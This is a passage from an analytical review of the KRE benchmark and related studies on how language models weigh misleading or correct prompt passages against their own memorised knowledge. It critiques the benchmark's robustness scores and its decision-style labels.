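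A third prompt made results worse. It told the model to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, but also to use it as the primary basis for the answer. Over known and unknown questions together, GPT-5.1's adoption of false answers rose from 42.7% to 74.8%. Its accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it abstained. The most likely explanation for these results is that models respond more to which source the prompt ranks first than to a general request for care. Lai and Huang tested this on later events by ranking the passage first without asking for a check, and adoption rose in all five models. The prompts also differ in other wording, so the experiment can't fully isolate the effect of ranking. But it suggests why KRE's hints had so little effect, since most told the model to use its own judgement without saying which source should take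 priority.

Ying and colleagues also tried teaching by example. They put three worked examples before each question, written by people, each with a passage of the same kind as in the test. In one version all the example answers were right, so that after a false passage the example showed the model how to ignore it. In another version they were all wrong, and a third version mixed the two. The results on the ECQA questions, in per cent, were:

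| Example answers | ChatGPT VR | ChatGPT RR | Vicuna VR | Vicuna RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no examples | 59 | 53 | 39 | 33 |
| all right | 60 | 55 | 31 | 51 |
| all wrong | 45 | 53 | 30 | 47 |
| mixed | 53 | 54 | 1 | 4 |

Examples with right answers barely helped ChatGPT here, and they hurt it on MuSiQue, where its VR fell from 35 to 28 and its RR from 74 to 61. On ECQA, Vicuna's RR rose by 18 points after examples with right answers and by 14 after examples with wrong ones. The Vicuna figures fit Ying and colleagues' suggestion that examples mainly teach a model what an answer should look like, and little about how to handle a conflict.

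With mixed examples, Vicuna nearly stopped giving right answers, which Ying and colleagues attribute to confusion about the pattern. Random guessing among five options would score about 20%, so a score of 1% or 4% probably means that the model had mostly stopped choosing an option in a form the scorer could use.

### What counts as a good score

A model that always follows the passage has a VR of 0%, an RR of 100% and an FR of 50%. A model that always keeps to memory has a VR of 100%, an RR of 0% and the same FR. Any mixture of the two also has an FR of 50%, because a model that follows the passage with probability *p*, whether or not the passage is true, has VR = 1 − *p* and RR = *p*, which average to 50%.

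This changes how one should read the gap between VR and RR. A model that followed every kind of passage four times out of five would score 20 and 80, which is not far from ChatGPT's 32 and 79. The gap shows which way a model leans, and says little about whether it can tell true text from false. (Ying and colleagues have a separate score for the lean, the decision-making style score.)

FR above 50% is more informative. Let *w* be the share of the known set on which the model fails under a false passage, by adopting the false answer or in any other way. Then VR = 1 − *w*, and

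FR = 50% + (RR − *w*) / 2.

For ChatGPT, RR is 79% and *w* is 68%, so it accepted true passages only 11 points more often than it failed on false ones. For GPT-4, with the corrected RR, the difference is 31 points. Even the larger difference may not come from judging the passages. A model that follows any passage when it is unsure, and keeps to memory when it is sure, will also score above 50%, because the unsure cases fall mostly in the unknown set. This behaviour is sensible, but the model would also follow a false passage on a subject it knows only slightly. KRE doesn't test for this, because it never shows a false passage on an unknown question.

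Four of the seven models scored below 50%, worse than either fixed rule, largely because they gave answers that neither rule would give. Gullibility alone doesn't explain such low scores, since a model that always believed the passage would score 50%. Vicuna, with an RR of 48%, failed on more than half of its unknown questions even though the passage supported the right option. Blind guessing would get about 29% of KRE's questions right, given the numbers of options. LLaMA-13B, which had no training in following instructions, scored 20% and 21%. Those scores mostly reflect how badly it handled multiple-choice questions, and we can learn almost nothing from them about how it weighs a document against its memory.

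Invalid replies distort the closed-book stage as well. Vicuna got 17.7% of the MuSiQue questions right without help, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It may have failed to name an option on some of the questions counted as "unknown".

VR is hard to compare between models because each model has its own known set. ChatGPT's covered about 63% of KRE and Vicuna's about 37%, so their VR scores come from different sets of questions. A model's VR can also fall when the model improves. Suppose its known set has 400 questions and it still answers 200 of them correctly under false passages, for a VR of 50%. More training adds 200 questions to the known set, and under false passages the model now answers the same 200 correctly plus 40 of the new ones. It gives more right answers than before, but its VR is 240 out of 600, or 40%. The obvious remedy is to compare two models only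 on questions that are in both known sets.

Reporting each model's results with its best-scoring instruction raises the scores somewhat. In the trials on the small sample, Vicuna scored from 54% to 79% with the twelve plain instructions, averaging 66%, and from 36% to 72% with the hinted ones. ChatGPT scored from 74% to 87% with the plain ones. Ying and colleagues chose the best-scoring instructions to reduce the bias that any single wording might introduce, and there is some merit in measuring each model at its best. But a user who tries only one prompt should expect lower scores. Some of the best instruction's lead will also be due to luck. The last two hinted instructions differ only by a typing error, yet ChatGPT scored 81% with one and 79% with the other.

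The equal weighting in FR is also a choice. It makes FR the expected accuracy if memory is right in half of all conflicts and the passage is right in the other half. This suits the Google Search experiment described earlier, where the split was close to even. A hospital with carefully maintained guidelines should give RR much more weight.

KRE also never shows a true passage on a known question, so FR can't detect a prompt that makes a model reject a correct answer that it can give unaided and that the passage supports. This happened when Lai and Huang told GPT-5.1 to check the passage. The model lost 550 correct answers that it had given with true passages under the ordinary prompt. Its unknown set had only 403 questions, so it could have given at least 147 of the lost answers unaided.

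Some later researchers have used KRE's material but reversed its goal. *FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the altered SQuAD and MuSiQue passages and, like FIDES, counts the passage's answer as correct. With an ordinary prompt, Llama-3.1-8B answered from memory instead in 13.6% of the MuSiQue cases and 16.4% of the SQuAD cases, which Zhang and colleagues call over-confidence errors. VR would have counted the same replies as successes where the memorized answer was correct.

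## Intuitive, dependent and rational: a theory of human decisions applied to models

A model that always follows the passage and one that never does both score 50% on factual robustness (FR), so FR can't show which source a model tends to follow. Ying and colleagues added the decision-making style score (DMSS) to measure this, and used it to sort models into intuitive, dependent and rational styles. They took these styles from research on how students choose careers. But DMSS also depends on how many of the questions a model could already answer, which partly determines which models get the flattering label "rational".

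### Students choosing careers

In 1979 the psychologist Vincent Harren published a model of how college students make career decisions. A student becomes aware that a decision is due, plans, commits to a choice and carries it out. Harren distinguished three styles of deciding. *Rational* students collect information and work through the options systematically, *intuitive* students go by feeling, and *dependent* students go by what family and friends think. Rational and intuitive students take responsibility for the decision themselves, while dependent students leave it to others.

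In 1984, Susan Phillips, Nicholas Pazienza and Howard Ferrin used the same styles to study how students' ways of making decisions relate to their opinion of themselves as problem-solvers.

In the October 2023 version of their paper, Ying and colleagues applied the scheme to language models by comparing a model's memory to instinct and the prompt to outside advice. Under this analogy, a model is intuitive if it answers from memory, dependent if it follows the passage in the prompt, and rational if it considers both.

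The analogy is loose. A chemist who ignores a leaflet that gives the wrong boiling point for ethanol is relying on knowledge, which Harren would probably not have called intuitive. A scale that runs from memory to passage also has to put "rational" in the middle, but it isn't a midpoint in Harren's scheme, since a rational student can listen to everybody's advice and reject all of it. The scheme also has no category for a model that declines to answer. Later psychologists added an *avoidant* style for people who put decisions off, and the reply "None" would fit it quite well.

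### How "rational" changed its meaning

By the 2024 version, Ying and colleagues had renamed the middle category "rational/irrational" and defined it as wavering between the two sources. They reasoned that a model that consistently prefers one source is at least predictable, while one that wavers is unreliable unless there is a good reason for the switching. They judge this by factual robustness (FR), calling the wavering rational if FR is high and irrational if it is low. They don't give a threshold, and they still label GPT-4 and Bard simply "Rational" in their results table.

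The change is an improvement, because the old definition assumed that any model giving a mixture of answers was weighing the evidence. But the style score now can't identify the rational style without another score.

Another problem is the choice of questions. Style was supposed to describe conflicts in which neither source has the better claim, such as when a user defines π as 462 and then asks for its first digit. But they computed DMSS on the KRE questions, which all have a right answer. Although they ignored which answer was right, the right answers still affect the score.

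### The score, step by step

The formula uses the same notation as VR and RR, with three additions: *b* is the false answer that the misleading passage supports, f(x) is the model's closed-book answer, and D is the known and unknown sets together. Two counts go into the score:

kept = (number of x in D⁺ with f(x, c⁻) = a) + (number of x in D⁻ with f(x, c⁺) = f(x))

followed = (number of x in D⁺ with f(x, c⁻) = b) + (number of x in D⁻ with f(x, c⁺) = a)

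DMSS = (kept − followed) / |D|

Each question scores 1 if the model keeps its closed-book answer, −1 if it gives the passage's answer, and 0 if it does something else. The average ranges from −1, for a model that always follows the passage, to 1, for a model that always keeps its closed-book answer.

For example, suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly from memory. When shown false passages on those 600, it keeps its right answer 300 times and adopts the false one 240 times. When shown true passages on the other 400, it repeats its own wrong answer 60 times and adopts the right one 320 times. Its score is (300 + 60 − 240 − 320) / 1,000 = −0.20.

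It helps to rewrite the score in terms of rates. Let *p* be the share of all questions that the model knows, N the rate at which it adopts the false answer on the known set, and K the rate at which it repeats its own wrong answer on the unknown set. Then

DMSS = p(VR − N) + (1 − p)(K − RR).

Ying and colleagues labelled four of their seven models dependent: Vicuna-13B (−0.31), ChatGPT and Claude (both −0.43) and LLaMA-2 (−0.46). They labelled GPT-4 (−0.10) and Bard (−0.01) rational, and only LLaMA-13B (0.39) intuitive.

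### The more a model knows, the more "intuitive" it looks

The score works as intended for a model that can't tell true passages from false ones. If the model follows every kind of passage with probability *q* and otherwise answers from memory, then VR and K are both 1 − *q*, N and RR are both *q*, and the score is 1 − 2*q*, which does not depend on the known share *p*.

It does not drop out for a model that can tell them apart. Imagine one that always picks the source that is right. It keeps every right answer (VR = 1, N = 0) and gives up every wrong one (K = 0, RR = 1), so

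DMSS = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

If this model answers 90% of the questions correctly from memory, it scores 0.8 and looks strongly intuitive, even though it adopts the correct answer whenever a true passage contradicts its memory. If it answers only 20% correctly from memory, it scores −0.6 and looks more dependent than any of the seven models in the experiment, although it handles passages in exactly the same way. The score changes because KRE gives the model a false passage whenever its memory is right and a true one whenever its memory is wrong, so the share of questions it answers correctly from memory determines how often keeping to memory is correct.

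Imperfect models show the same effect. The model in the worked example had VR = 0.5, N = 0.4, K = 0.15 and RR = 0.8. With a known share of 60%, it scored −0.20, a lean towards the passage. If the known share were 90% and the four rates stayed the same, the score would be 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.65, or about 0.03, and the model would seem to have almost no lean.

Those values of VR and RR are close to GPT-4's. Ying and colleagues didn't publish N and K, so those values are invented. With these rates, GPT-4's score of −0.10 corresponds to a known share of about 73%. A model with the same rates but Vicuna's known share, about 37%, would score −0.37, which is in the range they labelled dependent.

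They suggest that GPT-4 and Bard scored near zero because very large models both remember more and follow instructions better, and so balance the two sources. That could be true, but GPT-4's score could also be explained by its having learned more of the answers. In general, a larger share of known answers raises the score whenever VR + RR is greater than N + K, which is usually the case for a reasonably competent model. So as models learn more, we should expect their scores to move towards the "intuitive" end even if they treat documents just as they did before.

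Lai and Huang give a real example of a model's behaviour changing with what it knows. With their ordinary prompt, GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer on 42.7% of questions about events from before its training ended, and on 92.0% of questions about later events. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the figures were 33.9% and 80.5%. The six models they tested on the later events could answer only 1.3% to 10% of those questions unaided. Whether GPT-5.1 appears fairly independent or credulous therefore depends on whether the test uses older or more recent events.

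One fix is to weight the two sets equally, as FR does. The perfect model then scores zero however much it knows. If every reply matches one of the two sources, the equally weighted score is VR − RR, so FR measures how often the model is right and the style score measures which way it errs. The GPT-4-like model above would then score about −0.28, a clear lean towards the passage.

### What a score near zero can hide

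Even after that repair, zero is an ambiguous result. Here are five imaginary models, each of which knows half the questions and gives a definite answer to every question in the closed-book test:

| Behaviour once there is a passage | VR | RR | FR | DMSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the source that is right | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always picks the source that is wrong | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
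| Tosses a coin between the two sources | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Picks one of four options at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Always replies "None" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Ying and colleagues warn that a score near zero doesn't guarantee that a model sensibly considers both sources, since real weighing is hard to distinguish from random choice, and they advise checking FR as well. They moved this warning from the main text in the 2023 version to an appendix in the 2024 version, though the main text still mentions that such a model may be behaving randomly.

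FR separates the perfect model from the rest of the table, but the separation is much weaker for the real models. GPT-4's corrected FR of about 66% and Bard's 61% are above the 50% expected from a coin toss, so random choice doesn't explain their near-zero scores. But as explained earlier, a model can also beat 50% by following any passage when it is unsure. Whether to call that rational is partly a matter of taste, though Harren's rational student would at least have read the brochure critically.

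### Was LLaMA really intuitive?

LLaMA-13B's label may be unreliable, because the 2023 text describes the model as rational while the accompanying table lists it as intuitive. In 2024, Ying and colleagues settled on intuitive and attributed this to the model's lack of instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to do what a prompt asks. The other models had this training, which on this account makes them more likely to use the text in the prompt.

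LLaMA's published VR was 20% and its RR 21%, so the known set can contribute at most 0.20*p* to its DMSS. To reach 0.39, the model must have repeated its closed-book reply on at least 60% of the unknown questions, even though the prompt contained a passage supporting the right answer. On the known questions, it kept its right answer only 20% of the time. A model that favors its memory over the prompt should keep its right answers at least as often as its wrong ones, but LLaMA apparently kept its wrong answers three times as often.

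Unusable replies could explain the gap. The unknown set includes questions on which the closed-book reply was unusable, and DMSS counts a reply as "kept" if it matches the closed-book one. If LLaMA gave unusable replies both with and without the passage, and the scorer treated the two as the same, the question would count towards an intuitive style. This can't happen on the known set, where every closed-book reply is correct by definition.

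Suppose LLaMA could correctly answer a quarter of the questions without a passage (the known set), and that with a passage, 70% of its replies were unusable on both the known and unknown sets. On the known set, another 20% were right and 10% gave the false answer. On the unknown set, 21% were right, and every unusable reply repeated an unusable closed-book one. Its DMSS would be 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.49, or 0.39. These assumptions reproduce all three published scores without any preference for memory.

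This is an inference, because Ying and colleagues counted invalid replies for ChatGPT and Vicuna but published no count for LLaMA, and other combinations of rates would also produce 0.39. Picking the same letter every time is a less likely explanation, because it would have preserved the right answers too.

The question matters for their claim about instruction tuning. Vicuna-13B is LLaMA-13B further trained on conversations, so the two make a good comparison, and the score fell from 0.39 for LLaMA to −0.31 for Vicuna. If LLaMA's replies were mostly unusable, much of that fall came from Vicuna learning to answer multiple-choice questions in the expected form, and the fall would not be good evidence that the training made the model trust documents more.

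### Telling a model which style to adopt

Ying and colleagues also tried to change the styles by assigning roles. For the intuitive role, they told the model that it was an all-knowing and all-powerful expert, and that it must not believe any word in the context. For the dependent role, they told it that it was a minor with no formal education and virtually no knowledge, and must answer solely from the context. The results for three models were as follows, with FR computed here as the average of the two scores beside it:

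| Model and role | VR | RR | FR | DMSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, intuitive | 73% | 48% | 60.5% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4, no role | 50% | 81% | 65.5% | −0.10 |
| GPT-4, dependent | 26% | 88% | 57% | −0.42 |
| Bard, intuitive | 65% | 54% | 59.5% | 0.32 |
| Bard, no role | 54% | 68% | 61% | −0.01 |
| Bard, dependent | 39% | 84% | 61.5% | −0.36 |
| LLaMA-2, intuitive | 40% | 42% | 41% | −0.24 |
| LLaMA-2, no role | 25% | 62% | 43.5% | −0.46 |
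| LLaMA-2, dependent | 24% | 71% | 47.5% | −0.55 |

The roles moved every score in the intended direction, but they mostly raised one kind of robustness while lowering the other. The intuitive role raised GPT-4's VR by 23 points and lowered its RR by 33. The dependent role raised its RR by 7 points and lowered its VR by 24. GPT-4 had a higher FR with no role than with either. The only gain that came with little loss was LLaMA-2's in the dependent role, where RR rose 9 points and VR fell 1.

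None of the models came close to fully following the instruction to disbelieve the passage. A model that ignored the passage would have repeated its closed-book answers and had an RR near zero, but GPT-4 still got 48% of its unknown questions right. Forced guessing can't explain this, since blind guesses on KRE are right only about 29% of the time. Given the same instruction, LLaMA-2 followed the passages more often than its memory.

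The wording also makes it hard to tell which part of a role affected the model's answers. Each role combines a character with a rule about sources, and only the intuitive one includes an instruction to pick an option. Nobody tested the expert character and its rule separately.

*Adaptivity* is the distance between a model's DMSS in the two roles. A model that followed both role instructions perfectly would score 2. GPT-4 scored 0.80, followed by Bard (0.68), ChatGPT (0.45), Claude (0.39), LLaMA-2 (0.31), Vicuna (0.27) and LLaMA-13B (0.15). The models rank in the same order by FR, so adaptivity may largely reflect each model's general capability.

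They treat high adaptivity as a strength, which it is when an operator writes good prompts, but it also makes a bad prompt more harmful. When Lai and Huang told o4-mini to check the passage but to answer primarily from it, the rate at which it adopted false answers about older events rose from 33.9% to 87.0%. The new prompt changed 976 replies to the false answer and only six the other way. Almost three quarters of the 976 had been correct under the ordinary prompt.

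### An upper bound for someone who already knows

The last number in the scheme is an *upper bound* on factual robustness. It matches the average of a model's VR in the intuitive role and its RR in the dependent role. For GPT-4 that is (73 + 88) / 2, which Ying and colleagues report as 80. Bard's bound is 74 and LLaMA-2's is 55.

Reaching this bound requires assigning the intuitive role exactly when the passage is false and the dependent role exactly when it is true. Ying and colleagues called this a "God's-eye view" in their 2023 version. The bound measures how well a model follows instructions from someone who already knows which source is right, but it leaves out the harder problem of finding out which one is.

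Such a person would not need the intuitive role anyway, because they could delete the false passage and ask the question alone, which the model answers correctly by the definition of the known set. That would bring VR to about 100% and GPT-4's FR to about 94%, well above the supposed upper bound.

The practical advice that goes with the bound is more modest: make the model dependent when the retrieved text is probably correct and intuitive when it probably isn't. We can estimate from the table how good the operator's judgement would have to be. Suppose it is right with probability *r*, for true and false passages alike. When it is wrong, GPT-4 meets false passages in the dependent role (26%) and true ones in the intuitive role (48%), an average of 37%. Its expected FR is

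80.5*r* + 37(1 − *r*),

which exceeds the 65.5% it gets with no role only if *r* is above about 0.66. For Bard the threshold is 0.52, so almost any useful information about the passages would justify switching roles.

### Newer instructions, and a smaller price

The trade-off seen in GPT-4 in 2023 is not inevitable. Lai and Huang's stronger warning, which ranked the model's own knowledge first, pushed models towards memory with almost no loss of accuracy when the passages were true. Across five models, it restored between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers that the check-the-passage prompt had displaced.

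Their accuracy figure combines known and unknown questions, so the loss on the unknown ones could be larger than the overall loss, but not by much. GPT-5.1 had 403 unknown questions out of 1,825, so even if a one-point overall loss fell entirely on those, it would lower accuracy on them by less than 5 points, compared with the 33 points GPT-4 had lost.

The difference in wording is probably a large part of the reason. An instruction to believe nothing in the passage applies even when the model has no answer of its own, whereas an instruction to put its own knowledge first still lets it use the passage in those cases. But the models are also newer, and no experiment has given the same model both kinds of instruction.

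Jeripity Venkata tested two opposite instructions on five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For example, a prompt might state that David Nutter directed the film *Supercock*, which Gus Trikonis actually directed. When told to answer only from the document, the models gave its answer nearly 100% of the time. When told to use their own knowledge, they still gave the document's answer between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. If all their other replies came from memory, the models' DMSS would have risen from about −1 to somewhere between −0.4 and 0.9. Because the instruction can change the score this much, it makes little sense to describe a model's style without quoting the instruction it was given.

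### What the labels are still good for

The labels depend on the questions too. On the everyday questions of ECQA, ChatGPT knew 74.2% of the answers and had a VR of 59% and an RR of 53%. Those figures put its DMSS at zero or above, allowing for rounding, whatever its other replies were. On SQuAD, where it knew 65.3% of the answers and had a VR of 37% and an RR of 95%, its DMSS can't have been higher than −0.07 and was probably nearer −0.5. ChatGPT's overall label was "dependent", which would mislead anyone using the model for questions like those in ECQA.

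Under those conditions, an operator can use a strongly negative or positive score to predict which mistake to expect. If a model scores −0.43 with the operator's own prompt and kind of question, most of its errors will probably come from bad documents, and spending on better retrieval will help more than spending on a model that remembers more.

The score can't rank models from worse to better. *Task Matters* (2025), a study of how conflicts affect different tasks, found that pushing a model to rely more on its context, for example by repeating it, helps on some tasks but does harm on tasks where the model's own knowledge should dominate.

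VR and RR are more useful than the style label to an operator choosing a role. Let *m* be the share of conflicts in the operator's setting in which memory is right. The expected accuracy across all conflicts is *m* · VR + (1 − *m*) · RR, assuming the benchmark's rates carry over. With GPT-4's scores, the dependent role is best if memory is right in fewer than about 23% of conflicts, and the intuitive role is best if memory is right in more than about 59%. In between, GPT-4 does best with no role. The Google Search experiment described earlier falls in this middle range, since memory was right in 47% of its conflicts.

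## Is commonsense really easier to override?

The idea that commonsense knowledge is especially easy to override in language models goes back to an early version of the KRE paper. In the 2023 abstract, Ying and colleagues called models highly susceptible to misleading prompts, "especially for instructing commonsense knowledge". The results in the same version contradict this. Vulnerable robustness (VR), the share of known answers that a model keeps when shown a false passage, was lower on the encyclopedic questions than on the commonsense ones. The final 2024 version repeats that result and drops the claim from the abstract.

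The abstract may conflate two results. In the experiment, the weakness with commonsense appeared when the text was correct: it helped the models less than correct encyclopedic text did, as measured by resilient robustness (RR).

### The scores by dataset

ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B answered all four parts of KRE, with these scores in per cent:

| Source | Kind of question | ChatGPT VR | ChatGPT RR | Vicuna VR | Vicuna RR |
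|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | commonsense | 59 | 53 | 39 | 33 |
| e-CARE | commonsense | 42 | 69 | 37 | 60 |
| MuSiQue | encyclopedic | 35 | 74 | 17 | 53 |
| SQuAD | encyclopedic | 37 | 95 | 29 | 66 |

When the passage was false, ChatGPT kept about 48% of its known commonsense answers and 37% of its encyclopedic ones, while Vicuna kept 37% and 27%. When the passage was true, both models corrected a smaller share of their commonsense misses than of their encyclopedic ones. ChatGPT corrected 62% and 86% respectively, and Vicuna 45% and 62%. These averages weight each score by the number of questions behind it.

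Both gaps could arise because models follow encyclopedic passages more often than commonsense ones, whether the passages are true or false. This would lower VR and raise RR on encyclopedic questions. Ying and colleagues gave this explanation in 2023. In the final version, they also use it to recommend retrieval for filling gaps in factual knowledge and better training for filling gaps in commonsense.

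The lower RR on commonsense is the better supported half of the result, although Vicuna's RR is higher on e-CARE (60%) than on MuSiQue (53%). e-CARE has only two options, so a model that abandons a wrong answer will almost always choose the right one.

Even so, a low RR on commonsense text may reflect the extra inference it requires rather than a tendency to reject it. A SQuAD paragraph contains the answer, so the model only has to find it, but a commonsense explanation can require a further step. In one example, the context is "Foxes hunt chickens" and the question is where one would not want a fox, so the model still has to infer a place that has chickens.

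Faulty questions could lower the score too. ECQA adds explanations to questions from CommonsenseQA, a widely used test. Roewer-Després, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *ACCORD* that the test's answer key contains errors. One CommonsenseQA question asks for the first place that someone leaving the planet ends up. The key gives "outer space", but "orbit" is also an option and seems at least as good. If a model picks "orbit", the question goes into the unknown set, and if the model sticks to "orbit" after reading an explanation of "outer space", its RR drops. The unknown set collects all the questions on which the model and the key disagree, so it probably contains a disproportionate share of faulty ones.

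### Why the reverse result is shaky too

It would be tempting to turn the old claim around and say that commonsense is *harder* to override. KRE can't establish that either.

The four researchers who checked a sample of the false texts rated more than 95% of the encyclopedic passages highly misleading, but only a little over 65% of the commonsense ones. The gap is unsurprising, because the edited Wikipedia paragraphs kept most of their detail and sober tone, while the commonsense texts were short explanations, sometimes for absurd answers. One example in the instructions given to ChatGPT explained 1 + 1 = 3 by reference to "advanced mathematical systems".

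But the ratings can't be used to correct for this. A rater who knows where people eat hamburgers will find an argument for the wrong place unconvincing, while few raters know how long Western Europe controlled Cyprus. The ratings therefore mix the quality of the text with the strength of the reader's memory, and the experiment was supposed to vary only the strength of memory.

The instruction also affected the comparison. Ying and colleagues used whichever instruction gave the better score, and on the commonsense questions ChatGPT did better with a warning to rely on facts. With the plain instruction, its VR was 56% on ECQA and 37% on each of the other three sources. Without the warning, ChatGPT's greater resistance on commonsense questions came only from ECQA, which supplies barely a tenth of KRE.

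A more serious problem is luck. Suppose a model really knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly among *n* options on the rest. Its closed-book accuracy is

*k* + (1 − *k*) / *n*.

ChatGPT answered 34.6% of the four-option MuSiQue questions correctly without a passage. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 13% of the answers (*k*), and nearly two thirds of its "known" MuSiQue answers were lucky guesses. By the same calculation, the share of lucky guesses was 18% for SQuAD, 23% for e-CARE and 9% for ECQA. Vicuna scored below chance on MuSiQue, so its score gives no evidence that it knew any of the answers.

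When a model guesses, it has no knowledge that would lead it to reject a false passage, so the sources with the most guesses should have the lowest VR, and they mostly do. If ChatGPT dropped every lucky guess after reading the false passage, it would have kept about 95% of the MuSiQue answers it really knew, compared with 65% for ECQA, 54% for e-CARE and 45% for SQuAD. The true figures are surely less extreme, because a model can decline to answer instead of guessing. But assuming that every lucky guess is dropped moves MuSiQue from last place to first, and KRE provides no way to check that assumption.

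### Single sentences against commonsense

Both earlier and later experiments do show that text can override commonsense. *Counterfactual reasoning* (Li, Yu and Ettinger, 2022) tests models with a single supposition, such as "If cats had liked vegetables, they would be cheaper to keep." The next sentence says that families feed their cats either carrots or fish, and the test compares the probabilities a model gives the two endings. Without the supposition, GPT-3 preferred the ending that fits it (carrots in this example) in 14.7% of about 10,000 generated items. With the supposition, the share rose to 71.3%.

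Much of this was word association. Li and colleagues kept the supposition but began the next sentence with "In reality", which makes fish the right ending again. RoBERTa, a smaller model, preferred carrots in 61.4% of cases before the change and 57.3% after it, so it was mostly reacting to the word "vegetables". GPT-3 did better, falling to 28%. On the smaller set of hand-written items, though, it only fell from 68.8% to 56.2%.

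They also found that models were better at overriding their knowledge on items where that knowledge was stronger. A follow-up, *Counterfactual reasoning* (2023), reports the same pattern. The supposition is openly hypothetical, and a reader who understands it should go along with it, so neither result shows that commonsense is fragile.

The counterfactual task in FaithEval is closer to KRE. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) uses about 4,900 problems to test whether models stick to the text they are given. In one task, the text lacks the answer, and the model should reply that it is unknown. In another, the documents contradict each other, and the model should report a conflict. The counterfactual task pairs science questions with passages that contradict common sense or accepted fact, and the model passes if it answers according to the passage. *aiXamine* (2025), a collection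 of safety tests that includes FaithEval, gives the example of a passage in which wood is magnetic.

This test reverses the scoring of KRE's commonsense test, so models that are easily overridden should have done very well. But Ming and colleagues report that even leading models often failed to stick to the text, and that larger models were not reliably better. The best models from seven developers had combined scores between 30% and 77%. These scores are weak evidence on their own because they cover all three tasks, and a model can lose points on the other two for reasons unrelated to commonsense. They are consistent, though, with a November 2026 comparison in which models accepted FaithEval's passages less often than any of the others.

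### When both answers get the same text

ACCORD comes closest to a fair test of commonsense against the prompt. It takes 74 questions from CommonsenseQA and surrounds each with statements that begin "Suppose that". In the question about leaving the planet, one version supposes that outer space is part of a watch and that the watch is near the planet. It links every other option to an object that is *not* near the planet, so the answer that follows is "outer space". The second version supposes that the debts in the option "pay debts" are part of a forest, and that the forest is near the planet but the watch is not, so the answer that follows is "pay debts".

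The two versions have the same objects, sentence patterns and number of reasoning steps, and differ only in where the word "not" appears. If models simply followed the prompt, they would score equally on both.

Roewer-Després and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x22B on 2,864 of these puzzles, each requiring one to five reasoning steps. All three models did significantly better when the statements led to the commonsense answer, however many steps were needed. Irrelevant extra statements made little difference, but each added step lowered scores. After a few steps, the models scored below chance on puzzles whose statements led to an answer that contradicted common sense.

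The questions have five options, so a model that picked at random would be right 20% of the time. To fall below that, a model has to favor a particular wrong answer, and these models favored the commonsense one. They fell back on what they had learned when the reasoning became too hard.

That result suggests commonsense is not easy to override, but ACCORD makes the prompt's case unusually hard to follow, with claims such as "debts are part of a forest" that no false web page supports. Roewer-Després and colleagues also concede that they can't control how absurd a statement is. For example, "a fish is a type of rock" seems further from the truth than "a fish is a type of mammal". The models date from 2024, and current ones can follow much longer chains, so the collapse would probably now occur at a longer chain length, if at all. ACCORD also has no encyclopedic questions, so it shows that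 commonsense influences the answer but not whether it does so more strongly than a remembered date or name.

### Letting a mistake pass

People may also believe that commonsense is easily overridden because chatbots often play along with nonsense. Purkayastha, Kushare and colleagues (2026), in *Common Sense vs. Morality*, measured this with 802 short stories that each contain something impossible and end with a question about something else. In one, the narrator sits in a moonlit garden on the night of a new moon, when there is no moonlight, and wonders whether to stay or go back to work. Llama-8B praised the serene scene.

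The ten models tested, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, mentioned the impossibility in 2% to 26% of their replies. When Purkayastha and colleagues added a request to point out any logical contradictions, the range rose to 18% to 85%. Llama-8B improved from 26.1% to 84.5%, and Gemma-4B from 10.3% to 77.1%.

So Llama-8B could recognise the mistake in most of the stories where it hadn't pointed it out, and those stories hadn't overridden its knowledge. The original prompt had also told the models to answer the question in short, which gave them little reason to comment on the astronomy. Failing to mention a false premise matters to a user who would like to be corrected, but it is different from accepting the premise. Under KRE, the model would fail only if the question had been whether the moon was shining and it had answered yes.

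Purkayastha and colleagues also report that models noticed the impossibility more often when it concerned another character than when it concerned the narrator (30.1% against 22.0% for Llama-8B). This was true of all ten models, but some of the numbers can't be right. For example, Qwen-7B's overall score is given as 13.5%, but an average of its scores on the two kinds of story (5.7% and 7.8%) can't be higher than both.

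*CORECODE*, by Shi, You and colleagues, tests the same skill with everyday Chinese dialogues in which a model has to detect conflicts with commonsense. Neither test includes matching errors about encyclopedic facts, so a model that overlooks impossible moonlight might overlook a wrong date just as often.

### An experiment that could settle it

One of these later studies, *From Internal Conflict to Contextual Adaptation of Language Models* (2024), does compare kinds of knowledge. It found that context more easily changed a model's answers about static facts, which are unlikely to change, than about facts that change over time or that people dispute. This is little evidence for the 2023 abstract's claim about commonsense, because many encyclopedic facts, such as the dates of the Normans, are as static as commonsense.

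KRE itself needs surprisingly few additions. It has two kinds of question and two kinds of false text, but it tried only half of the combinations:

| | Short invented explanation | Rewritten paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense question | in KRE | missing |
| Encyclopedic question | missing | in KRE |

With only two of the four cells filled, we cannot separate the effect of the question from the effect of the text. Filling the other two would require one-line explanations for false dates and full paragraphs for wrong commonsense answers, such as an account of restaurant menus that leads to the wrong place for a hamburger. The two kinds of question should then be compared within each column.

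The questions should also have the same number of options, and people should agree on the right answer to each. To exclude lucky guesses, the experimenter would ask each question many times without a passage, in several wordings and with the options in different orders, and keep only those that the model nearly always answers correctly. The remaining commonsense and encyclopedic questions should match in how much probability the model gives to its answer. Detecting a difference of five percentage points in VR would require roughly 1,500 such questions of each kind, while detecting a difference of ten points would require about 400.

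The remaining difficulty is plausibility, which is partly a problem with the question itself. *Task Matters* offers a way to vary plausibility by giving the same question two contradictions, one more plausible than the other. A claim is plausible if it fits real-world knowledge and basic logic. For example, if a model's learned answer is that a boulder from an asteroid carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the claim that Mars's gravity made them is false but plausible. Human ratings of plausibility would bring back the problem with KRE's raters, so it may be better to ask the model. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) does this by having models label each input as factual, counterfactual or fictional before they use it.

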